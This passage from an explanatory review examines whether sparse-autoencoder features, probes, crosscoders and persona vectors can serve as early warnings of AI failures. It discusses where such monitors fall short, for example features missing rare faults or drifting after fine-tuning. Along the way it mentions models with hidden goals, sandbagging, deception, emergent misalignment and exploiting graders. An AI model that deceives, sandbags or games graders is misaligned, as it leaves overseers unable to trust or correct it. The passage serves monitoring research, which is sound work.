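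Amplifying a similar "AI disclaimer" feature in Qwen3-1.7B reduced disclaimers from 87.5 to 34.4 per cent, but suppressing it strongly enough also nearly eliminated them. When the researchers amplified it, the model often wrote about being "deep in contemplation" instead. Most of those answers kept repeating phrases, and only 12 of 96 passed a test for repetition and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The usual check for broken text, which looks for very short answers and repeated words or characters, had flagged none of them. A change in behaviour under steering can therefore be partly a breakdown in the model's output that standard checks miss.

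It is unclear how common such switches are. The researchers screened the 50 Qwen features most associated with this kind of self-reflective answer and found no other coherent case. However, by the time steering was strong enough to change Qwen's style, its text had usually deteriorated.

Steering several features together can also have effects that don't appear when each is steered alone. When researchers suppressed any one of three Qwen features, the model still gave intact instructions for making soup or changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three, it sometimes wrote a recipe that kept its layout but had meaningless codes in place of the ingredients. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with none of 360 when they suppressed other sets of three features. An operator who planned to suppress several features after an alarm would need to test them together.

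The Gemma label may still correctly describe when the feature fires, which is all a monitor needs. The mismatch matters if a developer used steering to confirm the label or plans to use it to correct the model.

### A new dictionary from every random start

SAE training starts from random numbers, and a different start can produce a different set of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the overall similarity of the pairs, once by comparing encoder templates and once by comparing decoder directions. They counted a pair as shared if both comparisons chose it and its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each.

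Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. About 35 per cent of the latents in each Pythia SAE still had no match in any of eight other SAEs. Some of these latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its nearest counterpart in another SAE fired on fragments of words.

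This affects the search for an alarm but not one already in use, because the weights of a finished SAE stay the same. If a useful latent appears in 30 per cent of SAEs, a team that trains a single SAE has a 70 per cent chance of missing it, and five independent SAEs would all miss it about 17 per cent of the time. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and for SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active. The SAE in which Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona also kept a fixed number active, and it was much larger. Similar persona features in other models suggest that such a prominent concept will usually appear in some form, but there is less reason to expect this of a subtle fault.

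Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, turned this variation into a score for individual features. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, and for each feature i calculated

pᵢ = (number of other SAEs with a matching feature) / 95

A match again meant a cosine of at least 0.7, this time between decoder directions only. The average was about 0.75, but most features reappeared in either almost every SAE or almost none. The unstable features fired less often and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them had little effect on the SAE's reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

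The unstable features had different directions in each SAE, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space, so they were not just noise. Each SAE seems to describe that region with its own set of directions, much as different pairs of axes can describe the same flat surface. If a warning depends on an unstable feature, monitoring the region may therefore work better than monitoring a single direction within it.

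Discarding unstable features altogether would be risky. Gerasimov and colleagues measured importance by average performance on general text, so a feature that matters only during a rare failure would look unimportant. Such a feature would also fire rarely, as unstable features tend to do.

### Using an old dictionary on a fine-tuned model

Developers would like to follow a feature through training by applying one SAE to every checkpoint. Wang and colleagues did this with their base-model SAE and noted that their fine-tuning was brief. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger change, from base models, which only predict text, to the chat models made from them, using six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

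The SAEs trained on base models still reconstructed the chat models' activations fairly well. The share of variation left unexplained rose by about 7 to 8 per cent. Most of this came from the switch from web text to conversations, and only 2 to 3 per cent from the change of model. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports similar results for Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. SAEs from its base and fine-tuned versions were nearly interchangeable except at the deepest layer tested.

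A dictionary trained on a base model can still reconstruct activations well after further training, but with a different selection of features. Galichin and colleagues examined the 13 to 17 per cent of tokens on which a base model and its chat version had clearly different activations. Of the features active in either model on such a token, typically only 10 to 50 per cent were active in both.

They then examined refusal in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. For each version, they found the 64 features whose activation rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only five features appeared on both lists. They used the chat model's 64 features to build a direction that controlled refusal. Removing it from the chat model cut safe responses to harmful requests from nearly 100 to about 10 per cent, and adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. The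 direction built from the base model's list had much weaker effects. Fine-tuning had apparently put existing features to a new use, and an auditor who relied on the base model's list would have missed most of the features on the chat model's list.

The small overlap may exaggerate the change, because a feature that fell from 64th to 65th place would count as a complete mismatch. Part of the difference may also come from the format, since the researchers read the activations at the end of a chat template in one model and at a line break in the other. However, latent 30277, from the public copy of the model with Claude's hidden goal, also suggests that features change with training, because it fired on different text before and after that model's training.

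In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) tracked these changes while fine-tuning separate copies of Google's Gemma 3 1B on logical inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and using tools. Raw activations changed little in direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 to their original values at every layer tested. The strengths of the SAE's latents changed much more. After 2,000 examples of logical inference, their cosine similarity to the original strengths was 0.874 at layer 7 and 0.557 at layer 22.

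The two results are compatible, because activations often have a large component in common and an SAE subtracts most of it before measuring its features. For example, (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99. Subtracting the shared offset (10, 0, 0) leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles and would activate different features. A high cosine between raw activations is therefore weak evidence that a warning feature still works. The fall in the latents' cosine does not prove that their meanings changed either, because Chopra did not compare it with the effect of random changes of the same size, which might also switch many latents on or off.

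The size of the change was also a poor guide to danger. At layer 22, the latents' cosine similarity fell to 0.71 both in the copy trained to refuse harmful requests and in the copy trained on mathematics, so an alarm triggered by large overall changes would have gone off for both. Chopra also reports that fine-tuning disrupted features unrelated to the task. After the inference training, features for computer code made up 40 per cent of those analysed at layer 22, though only ten were analysed.

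### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids relying on an old dictionary by learning a new one for two models at once. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024, and Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe how it works. Both models process the same text. The crosscoder computes one strength fⱼ for each latent from both sets of activations, but gives the latent a separate direction for each model:

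x̂_base = b_base + Σ fⱼ dⱼ,base

x̂_chat = b_chat + Σ fⱼ dⱼ,chat

These directions can have any length. If a concept matters only to the chat model, its base direction should shrink towards zero. Researchers compare the two lengths with the score

S = ½ [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

which is near 1 for a latent found only in the chat model, near 0 for one found only in the base model, and near 0.5 for one that they share. A developer could use it to pick out whatever fine-tuning had added and inspect those latents first.

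Minder and colleagues found that the original crosscoder often labels shared concepts as new. Its loss includes a penalty on fⱼ(‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,chat‖), which causes two kinds of error. One is complete shrinkage, where the penalty removes a concept that is present but weak in the base model. Suppose the concept contributes 1 to the chat model's activations and 0.2 to the base model's, and the penalty's weight is 0.5. Representing the base contribution would reduce the squared error by 0.04 but add a penalty of 0.1, so the crosscoder leaves it out. The latent then gets a score of 1, which wrongly indicates that the base model lacks the concept.

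In latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses a separate latent for each model to represent a concept that the models share. The penalty is the same as for a single shared latent, so training doesn't favor the shared latent, even though it describes the models more accurately.

To detect both errors, the researchers take a supposedly new latent and calculate how much of its chat direction best helps reconstruct each model's activations. If the amounts for the base and chat models are close, the concept was not new. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 latents that the original crosscoder assigned only to the chat model failed a stricter form of this check. A version called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of text and has no penalty on length, largely avoided the problem. Its chat-specific latents included several for refusal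 and one that fires when a user states something false.

To test whether these latents mattered, the researchers added them to the base model's activations and passed the result through the rest of the chat model. For the first few tokens of an answer, the higher-scoring half of the latents closed 50 per cent of the gap between this hybrid's predictions and the chat model's, while the other half closed 6 per cent. But over whole answers, the crosscoder's reconstruction error contained at least as much of the difference between the models as its latents did, so a fault could be in what the latents missed.

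Crosscoders also cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has begun to activate in different situations, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. Galichin and colleagues found the second kind of change for refusal. A warning based on such a change would still require someone to compare what activates the feature in each model.

Narrow fine-tuning is a further difficulty. It changes so little of a model's activity that a crosscoder can reconstruct both models well while ignoring the change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80 per cent of the dictionary for differences and add a second loss:

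L_Δ = ‖(x_tuned − x_base) − (W_tuned − W_base) z_Δ‖²

The columns of each W are one model's directions, and z_Δ contains only the strengths of the reserved latents. The added loss is small only if those latents account for the difference between the two models' activations. The researchers tested the method on ten model organisms, including models with emergent misalignment, false beliefs or a secret word. They counted a success if a latent could steer the trained behaviour and the passages that activated the latent most strongly matched that behaviour. The method succeeded on all ten, an earlier crosscoder that set aside shared latents succeeded on six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four.

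They also ran a control with two identical copies of Llama. No latent stood out, and all scores were between 0.492 and 0.506. But this is an easy control, because a developer's fine-tuned model will always differ from the original. A harder and more useful control would use a model fine-tuned on harmless data, to test whether the latents that stand out after harmless training can be told apart from signs of a fault.

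### What to check before relying on a warning feature

A developer can run most of these checks without an example of the real failure:

| Check | How to run it | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Insert the feature's most activating words into harmless text, and reword fitting examples to avoid them | The feature follows the words |
| Coverage | Write new texts that fit the label, in varied settings and at realistic lengths | The feature stays silent on many of them |
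| Steering | Steer at several strengths in both directions, and check that the text is still coherent | Behaviour changes in ways the label does not predict |
| Repeated SAE training | Train more SAEs from different random starts | No similar feature appears |
| Further model training | Repeat the wording and coverage checks on the new model, and compare it with a copy trained on harmless data | Different passages activate the feature, or it rises just as much in the harmless copy |

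Coverage is the most important check for a developer who wants to treat an inactive feature as a sign that nothing is wrong, and it takes more examples than Tian and colleagues used. The calculation is the same as for false alarms, so limiting the miss rate to 5 per cent requires 59 texts that fit the feature's description, with no misses. The steering check can wait if the developer only wants an alarm and will investigate each one by other means.

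Finding a similar feature in five out of five new SAEs would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that it appears in more than 55 per cent of such SAEs. Failing to find a similar feature is a reason to look at neighbouring features too, and does not necessarily rule out the original feature if it has predicted failures well.

The test texts cover only the forms of a failure that someone thought to include. A "deception" latent might activate on every story about betrayal that a developer collects and still stay inactive when the model itself lies, as such latents mostly did in the secret-role game of DeLeeuw and colleagues.

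## Are decomposed features better warnings than simple probes?

Simple probes usually beat SAE features at detecting a failure that developers can already describe and label. The case for features is stronger when nobody knows what the failure is. Researchers have often compared the two methods directly on known properties, but the case for features on unknown failures is harder to test because a test needs a failure that somebody has already identified.

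### Recognising harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained detectors to recognise users who wanted help with something harmful. They expected probes using SAE latents to do better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary probe can use every number in the activations, including some that match the training labels by accident, while a probe limited to a few readable latents should be less likely to rely on such matches.

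The training set contained 4,046 prompts for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, and some harmless prompts quoted harmful text but asked only for a word count. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training data.

The ordinary probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

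The SAE had lost part of the signal. When the researchers trained ordinary probes on its reconstruction instead of the real activations, performance fell by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. If these are differences in AUC, the chance of scoring a harmless prompt above a harmful one rose from about 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent on unfamiliar prompts. A developer who tested only on familiar prompts would hardly have noticed the loss.

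The SAE did help expose a flaw in the data. One of the latents that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks, which led the team to discover that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed such giveaways from the data, which probably improved the ordinary probe too.

### A wider comparison

Harmful intent is only one task, and it may be an unrepresentative one. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared detectors on 113 tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They did this first with five ordinary methods, then with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes were picked for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them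 slightly lowered the average test AUC.

They then made the tasks harder in ways that resemble work on rare failures, using as few as two training examples, making only 5 per cent of examples positive, or mislabelling up to half of the examples. SAE probes had no meaningful advantage on average under any of these conditions. The result for small training sets is most relevant to early warning, because a ready-made dictionary might be expected to help most when labelled failures are scarce.

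SAE probes also often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. In one task, detectors had to recognise sentences containing the phrase "living room". A latent that seemed to represent exactly this phrase had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations. It did not fire on the French phrase.

Weak baselines can make SAEs look better than they are. When SAE probes could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, they did better on 19.6 per cent of tasks than ordinary probes that read only the last token. Once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, that share fell to 8.7 per cent. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* says the team was "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" several times, until they found a strong baseline.

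### Why labels favour the probe

An SAE computes its features from the activations, so the features cannot contain any information about a failure that the activations lack. They may well contain less, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. If e = x − x̂ is the reconstruction error, a probe with weights w that reads the reconstruction gets

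w·x̂ = w·x − w·e

and loses whatever part of the signal is in e.

The toy layer described earlier shows how this can happen. A text with legal language of strength 2 and an insult of strength 1 gives activations of (1.4, −0.8), and the only active feature is legal language, at 1.4. A text with legal language of strength 1.4 and no insult gives activations of (1.4, 0) and the same feature values. A detector that reads only the features can't tell these texts apart, but a probe on the activations can, because the second number is negative only when there is an insult.

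This argument shows only that the best possible detector on the activations is at least as good as the best possible detector on the features. Probes could still do worse in practice, because researchers with few examples are unlikely to find the best one, and a good dictionary could make a good one easier to find. Only experiments could settle this, and most have either favoured the probe or, like *Beyond Liars' Bench*, generally found little difference.

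Neither method is reliable on new combinations of familiar concepts, according to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026). When a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, a linear rule that works for the combinations in the training data can fail on others. The paper proposes sparse coding, which searches for the best set of feature strengths for each input instead of computing them in one pass through an encoder. In the toy example, with λ at 0.1, this search would find the insult that the encoder missed. But searching at every token would take much more computation than running a probe, which matters for live monitoring.

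### Steering and detection in AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods on both detection and steering. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE latents for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, a language model wrote texts that expressed it, and the researchers used 144 examples with and without the concept to train the methods that needed labels. For steering, a judge rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read fluently (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

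3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which is low if any one of the ratings is low.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

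Much of the SAE's poor detection score came from its labels. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose a latent, the SAE's average AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the probe's. The SAE often contained a good detector, but the published label pointed to the wrong latent. This would be a serious problem for someone who had no examples and searched the labels for a word such as "sabotage".

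The results are less informative about hidden failures because the concepts were mostly visible in the text, as counting words worked almost as well as the best methods. The linear probe was among the best detectors in the table but steered worse than either SAE method, which is another reason to treat prediction and control separately.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark underrated SAEs. They relabelled the latents of Gemma 2 9B using the topic tags people gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a steering strength for each latent separately. On several of these sites, steering came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but remained below prompting. However, they tested only the 50 best matches between latents and tags for each site and layer. Their concepts therefore differed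 from the benchmark's and were probably easier, as prompting also scored higher on them than on the benchmark's. The results show that better labels can improve SAE steering, but not that SAEs can work without labels, because this method needs them too.

### The case for discovery

Peng and colleagues argue that these negative results all concern known concepts. In each test, the researchers chose a concept and then used a method to detect or insert it. SAEs have done better at discovering unknown concepts, such as which themes predict clicks on news headlines, or what a model represents after it writes the first line of a poem. A probe cannot discover such concepts, because nobody can label examples of a concept before knowing what it is.

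The work on emergent misalignment is the most relevant case for early warning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI write that SAEs let them make progress more quickly than simpler ways of finding directions in activations. They say the SAE immediately gave them hypotheses to test by steering and kept finding relevant latents in different experiments. They are describing their experience, and they give no measurements of how long the simpler methods took or what those methods found.

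The discovery was partial, because the researchers already knew that the models were misaligned. They did not know what had changed inside the models, and nobody had specified the toxic persona or the sarcastic characters in advance, so this counts as discovering an unknown concept by Peng and colleagues' definition. It is weaker evidence that an SAE would reveal a failure nobody had noticed.

The dictionary also gave more detail than a single misalignment probe could. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire increased factual errors. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice tended to activate sarcasm latents, and fine-tuning on subtly wrong advice tended to activate one for understatement. A developer might use such patterns to guess what was wrong with the training data. However,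 no fine-tuned model's mix of faults matched the effect of any one latent, and Wang and colleagues say their understanding of these links is limited.

Discovery depends on the dictionary containing the right feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, even though they explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Artificial data may be harder or easier than real activations, but a good reconstruction is poor evidence that a dictionary is complete.

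Training also puts the least pressure on an SAE to learn rare failures. Suppose a concept has a strength of 10 but appears on only one token in a million. Leaving it out adds 10² / 1,000,000, or 0.0001, to the average squared error. Leaving out a concept with a strength of 1 that appears on one token in ten adds 0.1, a thousand times as much. An SAE with a limited number of features will therefore tend to learn the common concept first.

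### Are readable features useful ones?

The case for discovery also assumes that a person can read a feature and then do something useful with it. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models to test whether SAEs with more readable features were also better for steering. They measured readability by having a language model describe a feature and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate the feature.

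The relationship between readability and usefulness for steering was weak, with a Kendall's τ of 0.298 (1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated). Ignoring ties, the more readable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65 per cent of pairs. The relationship was strongest among the SAEs with the fewest active latents per token (τ = 0.54) and was absent or slightly negative among those with the most.

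The researchers then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. They defined confidence as

C_k = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ, summing over the k most likely tokens

Selecting features with large changes in C_k improved steering scores by 52.5 per cent over the best earlier selection method. Among these features, the link between readability and steering disappeared. An auditor who reads the clearest features first may therefore overlook those that influence the model most.

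Jørgensen and Hansen's results are more encouraging. Steering with one of their latents usually produced the topic named in its new label, even when they skipped the step that selected latents for influence on the output. One of the two studies evaluated whole SAEs, and the other evaluated the best-labelled latents. Both measured usefulness by steering, so neither shows whether readable features make better warnings.

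### Directions built from a description

Between a probe trained on real failures and an unlabelled dictionary is a direction built from a written description. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known version, persona vectors, in 2025. The method starts with a trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up, and a short description of it. A language model turns the description into opposing instructions, some encouraging the trait and others discouraging it, along with questions that might bring it out. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and a judge checks which answers show the trait. The persona vector is

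v = average activation over answers that show the trait − average activation over answers that do not

To track a change during fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues ran the same prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and measured how far the average activation had moved along v:

shift = (h̄_tuned − h̄_original)·v / ‖v‖

In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, this shift correlated with how strongly the fine-tuned models showed the trait, with coefficients of 0.76 to 0.97. But shifts along one trait's vector also correlated with other traits, with coefficients of 0.34 to 0.86. So a shift along the "evil" vector may be better evidence that something has gone wrong than that the model has become evil in particular.

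Chen and colleagues could also predict changes in a trait before fine-tuning. They had the original model answer the questions in the training data, then compared its activations on its own answers with its activations on the answers in the training data. If the training data's answers were further along the vector on average, fine-tuning was likely to strengthen the trait. This could warn a developer early enough to change the data, but only about a trait that somebody had thought to describe.

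AxBench suggests that this approach can compete with an SAE even on the SAE's own concepts. Its training examples also came from written descriptions, and a set of 144 cost less than a cent. The difference between average activations on these examples gave the highest detection score in the comparison. In practice, then, a good description is often enough to generate the labeled examples.

A larger problem is that invented examples may not resemble the real failure. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on deception in role-play by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it in three other settings. Its AUC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained in those settings scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations contained the information, but the original probe relied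 on the wrong part of it.

Yoo and Skapars recovered some of the loss by using readable descriptions. They took the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most (the principal components). They then had a language model read the texts at the two ends of each direction, describe the contrast, and rate how likely it was to carry over to other settings. A new probe that used only the 19 best-rated directions scored 0.881 instead of 0.706 on the harder insider-trading test and 0.662 instead of 0.606 on sandbagging, without training on examples from either setting. The study covers one model and one training set, and the gain on sandbagging is small. Still, it suggests a way to combine the two approaches, by using readable descriptions to choose which directions a probe can use and labeled examples to fit its weights.

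### Why Google DeepMind changed course

After the harmful-intent experiment, Smith and colleagues announced that they would give basic SAE research a lower priority. They decided this because several other groups had reported similar results, and because clear successes against good baselines were rare and mostly in niche settings. They stressed that one negative result alone would not have justified the decision.

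*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, gives broader reasons. Newer models show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising tests and exploiting graders. Full reverse-engineering still seems far off, partly because SAEs leave a reconstruction error that shows no sign of going away. The team also thinks it measured progress badly. It spent much of 2024 trying to reduce reconstruction error for a given number of active latents, but learned little about whether SAEs were useful until it tried them on practical tasks.

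The team now recommends choosing a task with a measurable result and starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the chain of thought. Its main example is the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the most effective suppressed direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, not from the SAE. One audit does not show that paired prompts are generally better. The audit also used the SAE to find what had grown during training, which paired prompts could have done only if someone had first guessed what to compare.

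The team still calls SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery" but thinks researchers with a clear target do better to build a dataset for it. Peng and colleagues hold a similar position, so the two sides disagree more about how much effort SAEs deserve than about what SAEs can do.

### Choosing a tool

For a known failure with labelled examples, such as cheating on coding tasks, a probe on the raw activations is the sensible first choice. The examples should come from several settings, since a probe trained in only one may fail in others. An SAE can help check the dataset for giveaways such as the question marks. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by looking at which ordinary text most strongly activated a simple probe, so an SAE is convenient but not essential.

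When developers suspect a failure but have no real examples of it, they can start from a description of the failure. For example, if they worry that fine-tuning will make a model flatter its users, they can build a direction from pairs of flattering and non-flattering answers, then measure how far each checkpoint moves along it. They should also measure the movement after harmless fine-tuning to learn how much is normal. SAE latents with relevant labels are worth testing too, but AxBench's results suggest using the same written answers to choose among them, rather than relying on labels alone.

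To look for unforeseen failures, a developer can use model diffing and read the latents that changed most between checkpoints. The dictionary may not contain the latent that matters, so finding nothing is little reassurance. Simpler searches are also worth trying, since text-only tools did better than SAEs at finding the planted faults in AuditBench. If a latent suggests a fault, the next step is to write examples of that fault and train a probe on them. The probe will probably be a better alarm than the latent.
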